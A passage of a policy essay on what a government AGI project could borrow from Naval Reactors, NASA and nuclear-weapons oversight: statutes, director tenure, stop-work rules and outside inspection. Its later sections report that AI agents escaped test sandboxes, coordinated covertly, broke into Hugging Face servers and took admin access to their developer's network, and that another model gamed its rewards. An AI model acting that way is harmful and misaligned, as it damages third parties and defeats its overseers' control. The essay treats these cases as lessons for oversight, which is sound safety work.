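Congress then appointed another panel, led by Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral who had commanded nuclear submarines. In 2014 it concluded that the experiment with a semi-autonomous agency had failed. Legal separation had left authority unclear, and the NNSA and the rest of the department had overlapping staffs that argued about who was in charge. The panel recommended putting the weapons program back under the Secretary's full control. It also studied Naval Reactors as an example of success.

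Congress did not follow the main recommendation, and the NNSA is still semi-autonomous. Its work on the weapons has gone better than you might expect from the panel's verdict. For example, it finished producing a modernized version of the B61 bomb at the end of 2024. Both panels admired Naval Reactors and recommended a new place for the weapons program on the organization chart. But the Program had thrived under four parent agencies in turn, so its place on the chart was probably not what made it work.

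### NASA and the independent technical authority

NASA had already tried to set up an independent safety office after the Challenger disaster of 1986. The investigating commission wanted it to have direct authority over safety throughout the agency. NASA created a headquarters office that July, but its head never received that authority, and safety staff at the space centers still got most of their money from the programs they were supposed to check. GAO recommended central funding in 1990, but NASA didn't adopt it, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003).

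A NASA safety panel gradually lost its independence to the shuttle program. *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident*, by Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld, describes how NASA set up the panel in 1981 with members from its safety offices. The shuttle program asked to send advisers, who became members, and some of them became leaders. By 2000 the program ran the panel, program staff outnumbered the safety engineers, and a program official chaired it in violation of NASA's rules. The panel no longer covered problems the program considered familiar, such as insulating foam breaking off the fuel tank.

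By December 2002, the team comparing NASA's safety methods with the Navy's had produced only an interim report on the submarine force and had not yet studied Naval Reactors in any depth. On 1 February 2003, Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth because a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch, and all seven astronauts died. NASA had barely begun to learn from the Navy, so the accident doesn't show whether the Navy's methods would have worked there.

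The board that investigated the Columbia accident blamed NASA's organization as much as the foam. The shuttle program tracked 4,222 parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. The program manager controlled the budget, the schedule, the technical requirements and the waivers. The board recommended giving control of the requirements and waivers to an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule.

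The Columbia Accident Investigation Board offered NASA three models: Naval Reactors, the Navy's submarine safety program SUBSAFE, and the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks rockets for the Air Force. Rockets checked by the Aerospace Corporation failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. Some of that gap could come from differences in the rockets and in how much customers spent.

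Naval Reactors doesn't fit the board's recommendation very well. The board wrote that both Navy programs separate technical authority from program management. But a month earlier, NASA had said that Naval Reactors resembled the shuttle program, because one director is responsible for the budget and schedule as well as safety.

Both descriptions are partly right. A project officer at Naval Reactors can't waive a requirement unless the technical sections concur, so no project officer has all the power that the shuttle manager had. But the separation ends at the director, who is in charge of both. Naval Reactors' independence from its customer probably matters most, since the admirals who want the ships at sea can't overrule it on reactor safety. The shuttle program lacked that independence because it both set the rules and needed the launches.

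Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld think safety staff need independence from project managers but not from engineers. NASA had done nearly the reverse. It put safety staff in the quality assurance offices, where they had little prestige and were separated from the designers, and it let project managers decide how much safety work to buy. The example of Naval Reactors supports keeping safety staff among the engineers, but it does not support creating a separate safety department.

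NASA's team had also outlined three ways to make decisions that affect safety. A project manager could hear everyone and decide, with the others free to appeal. Everyone could have equal power to refuse and escalate the question, which is close to concurrence. Or a project manager, an engineering authority and a safety authority could each hold a veto, which is close to SUBSAFE. The second and third options give a worried engineer more power but make the manager somewhat less accountable.

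NASA soon opened an Engineering and Safety Center, whose specialists could test and analyze problems for any program. According to NASA (2004), it was drawing on experts from across the country by March 2004. The separate technical authority took longer. At a hearing in October 2003, House Science Committee chairman Sherwood Boehlert said the first ideas circulating within NASA "fall significantly short of the mark", according to SpaceNews. Admiral Harold Gehman, who had led the Columbia board, warned that cost and schedule pressure would return within a year or 18 months, and wanted a formal process in place before then.

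In early 2005 NASA set up an independent technical authority under its chief engineer. The chief engineer gave selected specialists written warrants to set requirements and rule on waivers for a particular system or field, a practice the Naval Sea Systems Command already used. This arrangement was close to what the board had asked for.

The warrant system lasted about a year. Michael Griffin, an aerospace engineer who became NASA's administrator in April 2005, replaced it with technical authorities who worked through the engineering and safety offices at the space centers. Program managers kept responsibility for their projects but needed the technical authorities' agreement to depart from the requirements those authorities owned. Either side could appeal a disagreement, ultimately to the administrator. The centers paid for the technical authorities separately from the programs.

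The revision gave up some independence, because engineers at a center still worked beside the projects they judged and shared the center's interest in winning work. In return, NASA could use its existing engineering departments instead of a few scattered warrant holders. Whether Griffin intended it or not, the result looked more like Naval Reactors, where the engineers responsible for a requirement do the engineering and a technically trained leader settles their disputes.

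The biggest test came in June 2006, before the second flight after Columbia. NASA's chief engineer and its chief of safety both declined to approve the launch because foam might still break off one part of the fuel tank. Griffin heard their objections but decided to fly. He reasoned that foam damage would not threaten the crew during launch, and that the astronauts could wait on the space station if the shuttle couldn't return safely. The two officials recorded their dissent but did not try to stop him, and the shuttle landed without serious damage.

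This showed that senior people could now object in writing and reach the top, which the engineers worried about Columbia's wing had failed to do. It also showed that the technical authorities could still be overruled. Griffin's defenders can credit his engineering background, while critics who think he gambled can point out that a safe landing doesn't prove the decision was right. The Columbia board had criticized managers for treating earlier safe landings as proof that their decisions were sound.

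The shuttle flew 22 missions after Columbia and lost none before it retired in 2011. It had lost two in its first 113 flights, and at that rate it had about a 68 percent chance of completing 22 flights safely. Better inspections in orbit and changes to the fuel tank also reduced the risk. The clean record is therefore only weak evidence that NASA's reforms worked.

### Legal power, people and technical control

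If legal authority were the main ingredient, INPO should have done worst and the weapons program best.

| Organization | Who controlled technical requirements | Power to stop work | How long leaders stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Reactors | Its own headquarters engineers | Yes | Usually about eight years |
| INPO | Power companies, under federal rules | No, but the regulator could | 4 and 14 years for the first two |
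| Energy Department under Watkins | Contractors, then a changing set of department rules | Yes | Under four years |
| NNSA weapons program | Often the managers responsible for cost and schedule | Yes | No fixed term |
| NASA after Griffin's changes | Engineers outside the program | The administrator decided | No fixed term |

INPO had no power to give orders, but its inspectors knew how to run a reactor, and its leaders stayed long enough for chief executives to take their warnings seriously. Watkins and the NNSA could order a plant to stop, and Watkins often did, but they had more trouble keeping enough skilled people to say what the plant should do differently. About 80 percent of Naval Reactors' headquarters staff were scientists and engineers in 2004, according to Matthews and colleagues, while some of the Energy Department's local managers had no technical background.

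Four cases are too few to settle the question, and these organizations did very different work. Power companies could copy the Program more easily because they also ran pressurized-water reactors or similar machines, and an unreliable plant cost them money. A weapons plant has no competitors and sells nothing, so its managers lose less when it is idle.

INPO worked alongside a regulator that could shut down a plant, so its example also shows that people alone are not enough. Three Mile Island had Navy-trained operators and a regulator with legal power, but no organization checked whether the operators understood their own plant.

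The outcomes are also hard to compare, because serious accidents are so rare. Matthews and colleagues point out that the weapons complex had gone 60 years without a major catastrophic accident. The closest it came was a plutonium fire at Rocky Flats in 1957. Since the Program had also avoided a catastrophic accident, the case for it has to rest on smaller problems in the weapons complex, such as repeated accidents, unreviewed waivers and leaders who didn't know what their contractors were doing.

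Matthews and colleagues proposed that the Energy Department copy the Program's technical control more directly. They wanted a central authority that sat above the managers who ran the weapons work and controlled nuclear safety standards and waivers. Senior managers responsible for safety would need technical degrees, nuclear safety experience and terms of at least five years. Because top officials would still come and go, career safety officers with their own expert staffs would advise them. The safety board recommended a central authority in May 2004, and the department accepted. It named central technical authorities the next year, including one for the NNSA, but didn't adopt the five-year terms.

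At Los Alamos, the number of people who could do the detailed work kept falling. In August 2011 technicians there set eight rods of plutonium side by side for a photograph. Too much plutonium in one place can start a chain reaction and give off a deadly burst of radiation. Nobody was hurt, but most of the laboratory's specialists in preventing such accidents left over the next two years, many frustrated with its managers. In June 2013 the laboratory's director stopped most work in its main plutonium building, and the laboratory took more than three years to restart all of it.

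## Which legal features a government AGI project could copy

A good statute would not by itself make a government AGI project safe. The NNSA had legal power from its first day and still struggled to find enough people who could judge a contractor's work. But skilled people also need someone who can back them up when a president wants to go faster, and the Program's legal features help with that. As of December 2026, the United States has no publicly known government AGI project. Several existing bodies and proposals could grow into one, and the president can replace the officials who run those bodies at will.

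### What exists and what people have proposed

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The commission wanted long-term contracts and funding for AI companies, but it did not specify who would run the program or for how long.

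The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program is a better guide than the Manhattan Project for anyone who expects to run a dangerous technology for decades. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs in about three years under an Army general, and most members of Congress who voted for its money didn't know what it was for. In 1946 Congress moved the work to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission.

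President Trump also invoked the Manhattan Project when he created the Genesis Mission in November 2025, but the mission has a narrower purpose. Under Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), the Energy Department is combining its supercomputers with federal scientific data to train AI models for research. The Secretary of Energy carries out the order, and the president's science adviser provides "general leadership". The Secretary may choose a "senior political appointee" to run the mission day to day. The order sets no term, technical qualification or removal rule for that position.

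Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the mission. He has a technical background as the former head of IBM's research division, but his successor wouldn't need one. Gil calls the mission a "decade-long endeavor" in FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord on "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI. Each company promised to control its models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of oversight. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the promises are not legally enforceable. The companies choose their own auditors, and Business Standard's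 *US AI accord* notes that the text doesn't specify a single testing method.

The accord relies on company directors who can resist pressure. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, signed it and then resigned on 12 November over an unrelated matter. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that his board said it did not intend to bring him back, but reinstated him 11 days after he resigned, following pressure from Trump and Vice President JD Vance. Directors who give in to a president about their chief executive might also give in about an audit.

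Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force in a social media post on 4 October and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The Force coordinates policy and does no research. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Nothing announced so far gives Clayton the power to stop a company or laboratory from training a model.

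Hastings-Woodhouse offers the most detailed design, though she takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development. She proposes that Congress create a civilian board of technical experts. The board could approve or refuse the project's plans to train a large model at a new scale or to use a finished model internally for particular kinds of research. The riskiest decisions would need more than a simple majority. She also suggests a special inspector general to audit the project, because the government's ordinary auditors probably lack the technical knowledge.

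| Body or proposal | Who leads it | For how long | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The commission's AGI program | Nobody named | Not stated | None until Congress acts |
| Genesis Mission | Darío Gil, under the Secretary of Energy | No fixed term | Executive Order 14363 and yearly funding |
| White House accord | The six companies | No fixed term | None, since it is voluntary |
| Super Intelligence Force | Jay Clayton | No fixed term | A presidential announcement |
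| Hastings-Woodhouse's project | A board of technical experts | Not stated | An act of Congress that nobody has passed |
| Naval Reactors | William Houston | Eight years | Executive Order 12344, which a statute keeps in force |

### Which two departments

Rickover's second post, at the AEC, gave him power because the AEC controlled reactors and the Navy could not get them elsewhere. No law gives any department similar control over AI. Companies own the most capable models, control most of the computing power and employ most of the people who know how to train models. A general who disliked an AGI director's limits could therefore buy a model from a company.

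The Departments of Energy and Defense are the obvious pair to share an AGI project. Energy has supercomputers, secure laboratories and long experience of keeping secrets, and it already shares Naval Reactors with the Navy. Defense would probably be the customer pushing hardest for quick results.

The Commerce Department is the main alternative to the Energy Department. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests AI models, and the department licenses exports of advanced chips, which is the closest thing the government has to control of AI's raw material. But Commerce also promotes American business, much as the AEC promoted the reactors it regulated. Lau and colleagues report that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, although none had shipped. Members of both parties now want stricter rules.

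A copy of Executive Order 12344 with the names of the departments changed would give the director two titles and very little power. Congress would have to add three things:

- Energy would have custody of the project's large computers and trained models, as the AEC had custody of nuclear material.
- Energy would have a legal duty to protect the public from the project's models.
- Defense could not train or use a model above a set scale without the director's approval, even if it bought the model from a company.

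The third rule is the hardest to write. President Biden's 2023 order on AI made companies report on any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and Congress could start with a similar threshold. But engineers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing, so the director would need the power to change the threshold.

Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the president may already be able to direct chips and computing to a government project under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put defense orders first. Lawyers disagree about the limits of this power. Because the president would hold it, it would do little to protect a director from the president.

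The joint office could fail even with a good statute if both departments wanted more capable AI quickly. The Energy Secretary has little to gain from getting a submarine to sea sooner but might gain a lot from a more capable AI model. The Genesis order describes a "race for global technology dominance", and a Secretary who is supposed to win that race would be a poor check on a general who also wants to win it.

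*Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?*, by two Navy officers in War on the Rocks, proposed a smaller version of the joint office. One officer would run the Navy's AI work, with extra authority from the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center through a signed memorandum. The center was new at the time, and the Pentagon merged it into another office in 2022, so the officer would have lost that second source of authority within a few years. The two roles would also have been in the Defense Department, where one Secretary could overrule both.

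### A qualified director with a long term

Executive Order 12344 requires the director to have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion. The technical background requirement would do little without the experience requirement. Jay Clayton, for example, has spent his career in law and finance, but he earned an engineering degree in 1988 before he went to law school, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, so a loosely written rule might let him run an AGI project. His background may be fine for a group that coordinates policy, but the head of an AGI project would have to decide whether a model is safe when the engineers disagree.

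A strict experience requirement would limit who could lead a new project. When Rickover took charge in 1948, he had worked on atomic energy for only about two years. The 1982 order could require experience because the Program had been training people for decades. Today most people who have led the training of a very capable model work at a handful of companies and may own valuable shares in them. Congress would have to make a director sell those shares, which might put off some of the best candidates.

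Ordinary expertise in AI might not be enough either. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and those who knew the ideas tended to worry more. She would choose board members who understand how people could misuse AI or lose control of it. That makes sense, but opponents could say it fills the board with people who already agree. The law that created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board partly addresses this problem by allowing no more than three of the board's five members to belong to one party. The National Academy of Sciences also keeps a list of qualified people for the president to consider. Congress could require a similar list for an AGI director, which would add an outside check that Naval Reactors lacks.

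The right term length is less clear for an AGI project than it was for reactors. A director who started an eight-year term in December 2018 would be leaving now, and would have taken the job before OpenAI released GPT-2, a model whose output often became incoherent after a few paragraphs. Much of what that director knew at the start would be out of date. But a long term is mainly meant to keep directors in office long enough to face the results of their decisions, and in AI those results may arrive within months. A term of five or six years would still be longer than one presidential term.

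A fixed term is also weak protection if the president can end it. Congress gave the FBI director a ten-year term in the 1970s without limiting the president's power to fire the director. Trump fired James Comey after less than four years in the job, and Comey's successor left early in January 2025, after Trump had chosen a replacement.

### Two officials to end the term

Congress could require by law that the Secretaries of Energy and Defense both agree before ending a director's term early. As with Naval Reactors, the rule would mainly delay a removal and draw attention to it.

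Requiring two Secretaries to sign off on the director's dismissal may be easier to defend in court than banning dismissal without a good reason. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a ban of that kind for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose single director had considerable independent power. The two-signature rule limits the president less, because the president can still dismiss either Secretary for any reason. Congress would also have to decide who appoints the director. The Constitution lets department heads appoint only "inferior" officers, so a director with no real superior would probably need a presidential nomination and a Senate vote.

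The second signature helps only if the two signers have different interests. If Energy and Defense were both in a hurry, Congress could require the consent of Hastings-Woodhouse's board instead of one of the Secretaries. The board's members would also need protection from dismissal. Trump's dismissal of a Nuclear Regulatory Commission member in 2025 suggests that a board seat may be no safer than the director's job.

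Congress could also require the president to explain a removal in advance. The law already requires 30 days' notice before a president dismisses an inspector general. In January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen without that notice, and a federal judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. Hastings-Woodhouse's special inspector general could be dismissed the same way. If courts won't reinstate people, Congress can punish an unlawful dismissal mainly through its control of the budget and its hearings, and both are slow.

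A year-long legal dispute would matter more to an AGI project that trains a new model every few months than it does to a submarine reactor, which takes more than a decade to design. The AGI project could end before the dispute is resolved.

### Freezing an order

An executive order by itself protects little, as recent AI policy shows. Trump revoked Biden's AI order, including its reporting rules for large models, on the day he took office in January 2025. About 17 months later, he signed an order that lets companies voluntarily submit their most powerful models for government review up to 30 days before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Any staff who had built their work around the first rules would have had to start again.

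The *GENESIS Act* (2025) would protect the Genesis order much as the 1984 defense act protected Reagan's order. Its one substantive sentence would give the order "the force and effect of law". Representative Mike Kennedy of Utah introduced the bill eight days after Trump signed the order. The bill went to the House science committee, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the next Congress begins in January 2027.

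Passing it would keep the mission in the Energy Department but wouldn't keep Gil in his job, because the order doesn't protect his position. The order contains rules on cybersecurity and on vetting the people who use the platform, but it doesn't require anyone to test the models for dangerous abilities or explicitly authorize anyone to halt training. If Congress wanted to protect an AGI project's safety staff, it would first have to give them powers like these.

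Congress could then leave the protected office without money. Both chambers rejected the administration's $1.2 billion request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in fiscal year 2027, FedScoop reports. A Senate draft offered at most about $468 million for Genesis work, less than a quarter of what Naval Reactors gets from the same department. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other help. A director who depended on that help would find it harder to refuse the companies' requests.

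### Protection before a record

Rickover had run the Program for 33 years when Reagan set out its structure in an executive order, and Congress protected the order less than three years later. By then the structure had a long record that Congress could judge. If AGI could arrive before the end of the decade, as some people in the industry predict, an AGI project would need protection long before anyone knew whether its structure worked, and Congress might protect a bad one.

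The Program's history suggests that Congress could decide now who may hold the most capable models in a government project, and wait to settle the details of the organization. Congress gave the AEC control of atomic energy in 1946, two years before Rickover had an office, and protected the director's powers later. It could pass the 1946 law without knowing how a good reactor office worked, because the law only had to settle who should hold the dangerous material.

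The director would still need some protection in the meantime. Congress could protect the post for a limited period, perhaps six years, and require a new vote to extend it. An expiry date would let Congress correct mistakes, but it would also let opponents end the protection by doing nothing when the period ran out. They can't do that to Naval Reactors, whose protection has no expiry date.

Rickover relied on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy until Congress abolished it in 1977, and some people in Congress want a similar committee for AI. Senator Chris Van Hollen backed one in his campaign to replace Chuck Schumer as Senate Democratic leader, which he lost on 1 December. Hakeem Jeffries, who should become House speaker in January, has not ruled out a select panel. According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against the idea to keep their own jurisdiction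 over AI. Congress could form a committee without the president's signature, so this would be the quickest kind of protection to set up, but it would also be easy to lose, as Rickover's was.

A statute is harder to get, because presidents rarely welcome limits on whom they can dismiss. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, and Democrats will have at least 259 and 56 seats. As it did in 1984, Congress could put the protection in the yearly defense act, which a president is reluctant to veto. Lawmakers are already trying to add rules on chip exports to this year's act.

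### The danger of an unelected director

All of these features make it harder for an elected president to control the person who runs the project, and with AGI that could itself be dangerous. The director of Naval Reactors controls reactors that power ships, but an AGI director might control a system that could write software, plan military operations, find weaknesses in other countries' networks and do the work of many of the officials who are supposed to supervise it. If the director misused the system or made a terrible mistake, voters would want an elected official to be able to step in at once. The worry is reasonable even for reactors, because for years almost nobody in the government could overrule Rickover.

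Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that a government project would concentrate power but leaves the problem largely outside her paper. She points out that a few companies already train the most powerful models, and voters can't dismiss their chief executives either. This is true but not very reassuring, because the government can regulate companies and companies compete with one another. A single state project would remove the competition and leave the government to police itself.

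Her better answer is to limit what the protected people decide. The board would judge only whether training or using a model is technically safe, while elected officials and their advisers would decide what to do with it and how to deal with other countries. The Program works roughly this way, since the director sets a reactor's limits and fleet commanders decide where the ship goes. But she concedes that the line is less clear for AI, because fear of a rival could affect how much risk the board accepts. Refusing to train a model might also be the most important strategic decision a government makes that year. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and a president who agreed would not see a refusal as a technical matter.

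A new president who thought the director was dangerous could appoint two new Secretaries and have them end the director's term, which might take weeks or months. This weakness in the two-signature rule is an advantage when the director is reckless, because the rule wouldn't keep that director in office for eight years. It would still slow down a president who wanted to remove a careful director. A ban on dismissal without a good reason would be harder to get around, so it would be more likely to keep a reckless director in office.

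Congress could also make training easier to stop than to start. Hastings-Woodhouse would let the president order an immediate halt to training but would require the board's approval to resume it after a safety pause. If the law required the agreement of both the president and the director to train a more powerful model, and let either of them stop it, a protected director could delay the project but could never use it alone. An overcautious director could still hold the country back while a rival moved ahead, but a president could reduce that risk by publicly replacing the director through the two Secretaries.

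The arrangement depends on Congress finding out when the president and the project's director disagree. An AGI project would be highly classified, and the Genesis order sends its annual report to the president, through the science adviser and the budget director, without requiring a copy for Congress. If an AGI project reported the same way, the president's staff would decide whether Congress learned that the director had objected. The law would have to let the director report directly to a few members of Congress with security clearances, and require the president to tell them within days if the director refused to go ahead.

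## Whether the Program's engineering practices fit AI development

A director can refuse to train a dangerous model only if somebody notices the danger and reports it. In the Navy, engineers and crews do this by writing down requirements, signing reviews, reporting small mistakes and stopping any job that looks wrong. AI companies have versions of several of these practices. In July 2026, an incident at OpenAI tested how well its staff reported problems and stopped work.

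### Missed warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. The models ran as agents, which take many steps without a person directing each one, and OpenAI had tried to cut their test environments off from the internet. The agents found ways out and shared what they learned on an improvised message board. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mostly to look for answers to the test. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own network.

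Axios and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) give the sequence of warnings.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the board | On-call staff decided the evaluation could continue |
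| 4–8 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out a shared software service | The security team closed some gaps, rebuilt the service and restarted evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect it |
| 19–20 July | Another alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's network | Staff began stopping runs and linked the attack to their own agents |

OpenAI's team saw the problem in May, about six weeks before the attack, but the news did not reach the people who needed it. In the Program, that sighting would probably have counted as at least a near miss and led to a formal review.

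The June decision is more worrying because the people who made it could have stopped the evaluation. They knew agents were using the board to move through the network but let the test run. They may have thought it was harmless, since nobody had yet seen agents attack another company.

OpenAI also had software that scans a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but wasn't running it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because engineers had improved the software using what they learned from the incident.

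Even after its internal investigation, OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials involved and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

OpenAI's disclosure of the incident helped another company. Two days later, on 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing its own records and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered real computer systems without permission during tests. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat. The Program routinely shares serious reports, but Anthropic's search depended on a competitor choosing to publish.

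A government AGI project could require such reports and send them faster. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests adapting a system that US intelligence agencies set up in 1959 for urgent warnings. Critical intelligence had been taking nine and a half hours to reach the White House, and the system cut that to under an hour in its first year.

### Stopping and restarting

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it stopped much more than the evaluation at fault. It immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then cleared the work piece by piece. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on its latest models meant for release. That pause lasted two weeks, and the company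 held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It was still holding some smaller experimental runs on 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

The break-in was only one reason for the slowdown. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was about to release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI's preparedness framework, a set of written rules first published in 2023, required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. This is good evidence that a written rule can delay a valuable product. But OpenAI wrote the rule, judged whether Astra had crossed the threshold, and then decided that its own safeguards were good enough for release.

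OpenAI has also shifted the burden of proof when something looks wrong. After the most serious kind of alert, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June the on-call staff could let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The new rule is closer to the Program's habit of stopping first. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it relies on uses computing equal to about 20 percent of that used by the work being monitored.

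The company has written clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, though its public summary doesn't name those people. In the Program, the director has the final say on a restart.

Anthropic had stopped work several times before its own incidents became public. In February it threw away three days of training after a model showed signs of gaming its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month because staff were producing tasks faster than its systems could check them. Reviewers flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks in use, and each repaired task needed a new certificate before the company could train on it again. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed valid warnings as false alarms, as OpenAI's staff in effect did in June.

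After the July disclosures, Anthropic paused outside hacking evaluations and, for several weeks, its riskier training tasks, but it did not stop all training. It argued that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI were therefore setting different standards for when to stop, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

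### Written requirements, safety cases and margins

Most large AI companies now have written safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, describes how these policies typically name dangerous abilities to test for and set conditions for halting development if protections are inadequate. The Program's specifications are much more detailed, because they set requirements for individual parts and procedures. The nearest counterpart in AI development is probably the specification that Anthropic introduced during its April freeze, which every training task and reward must now meet.

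A rule also has to apply where the danger is. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers released models, but it covers internal models only in some cases. The model behind most of the July attack was internal and ran without the safeguards that OpenAI gives its customers' models. The Program has no such gap, because the same director is responsible for its training reactors and its ships.

Companies can also fail to apply their own rules. Anthropic uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters were off for about 133 million conversations with contractors over eleven months. Anthropic disclosed this itself, but an inspector with a list of places to check might have found it much sooner.

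Naval engineers analyze a reactor before anyone starts it. The proposed counterpart in AI is a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries already use safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to release. OpenAI has taken a step in this direction by requiring Astra to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended, before wider use inside the company.

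One difficulty is that developers learn what a model can do mainly by running it. To measure its hacking ability they reduce its protections, so the test itself can cause an accident. Engineers can still analyze the test beforehand. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the July evaluation, and those 198 included 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to confirm that every task is solvable. The testers should also have the model try to escape from the test environment, under close supervision and without internet access, before the real evaluation.

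Large margins are the hardest of these practices to copy. A reactor designer can calculate the temperature at which fuel fails and keep well below it, but nobody can calculate when a model will start attacking other companies. Developers can instead build a margin into their procedures. Hastings-Woodhouse would require staff to report a dangerous ability well before it reached the level that required a pause. Developers can also add layers of protection, which Anthropic admits it had neglected. Its tests relied largely on the environment being configured correctly, and in July's cases it was misconfigured.

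### Signatures and dissent

The main AI companies have bodies that review important decisions. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) lists a Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI, several councils at Google DeepMind, and, for high-risk cases at Anthropic, the board and the separate Long-Term Benefit Trust.

These groups consider a few large decisions, such as whether to release a model, while the Program's concurrence process covers even a change to one valve. The July incident began with small things, including a shared software service and some unsolvable tasks. If the evaluation had needed a security engineer's signature, the engineer might have asked what else the agents could reach through that service. Requiring such signatures would slow AI developers considerably, because they create training tasks very quickly, but Anthropic's month-long freeze suggests that a company can survive slowing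 down for a while.

Recorded dissent has a weaker counterpart in AI development. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed a public letter in 2026 calling for more coordination on the pace of development, but signing a letter is different from objecting to a particular test. No major laboratory appears to publish how many technical objections its staff record or what becomes of them, and the Program doesn't either.

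Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a government project have a dissent channel that must resolve the concerns raised, with a surrogate who can argue for the objector. She would also let technical staff start an emergency pause themselves. At Naval Reactors, dissenters argue their own case to the director. A surrogate would protect someone who feared for their job, but might struggle to answer a detailed technical question.

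### Outside inspectors

Outsiders got an unusually close look at the July incident. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organization, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period included the attack on Hugging Face but not the warnings in May and June, so the investigators could judge the agents' behavior better than that of the managers.

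METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, including whether training had rewarded the behavior and whether the company's planned fixes would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Even that would differ from the Program's inspections, because Naval Reactors' field staff are on site before anything goes wrong and can stop work.

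Investigators who need a company's permission to enter have a reason to stay on good terms with it. Rickover worried about his representatives becoming friendly with contractors even though they worked for him. He told one of them not to dine with the contractor's people, and added, "You're not even to let your dogs get friendly with their dogs" (quoted in Yang, *Rickover’s Lessons*).

### People, pay and the models themselves

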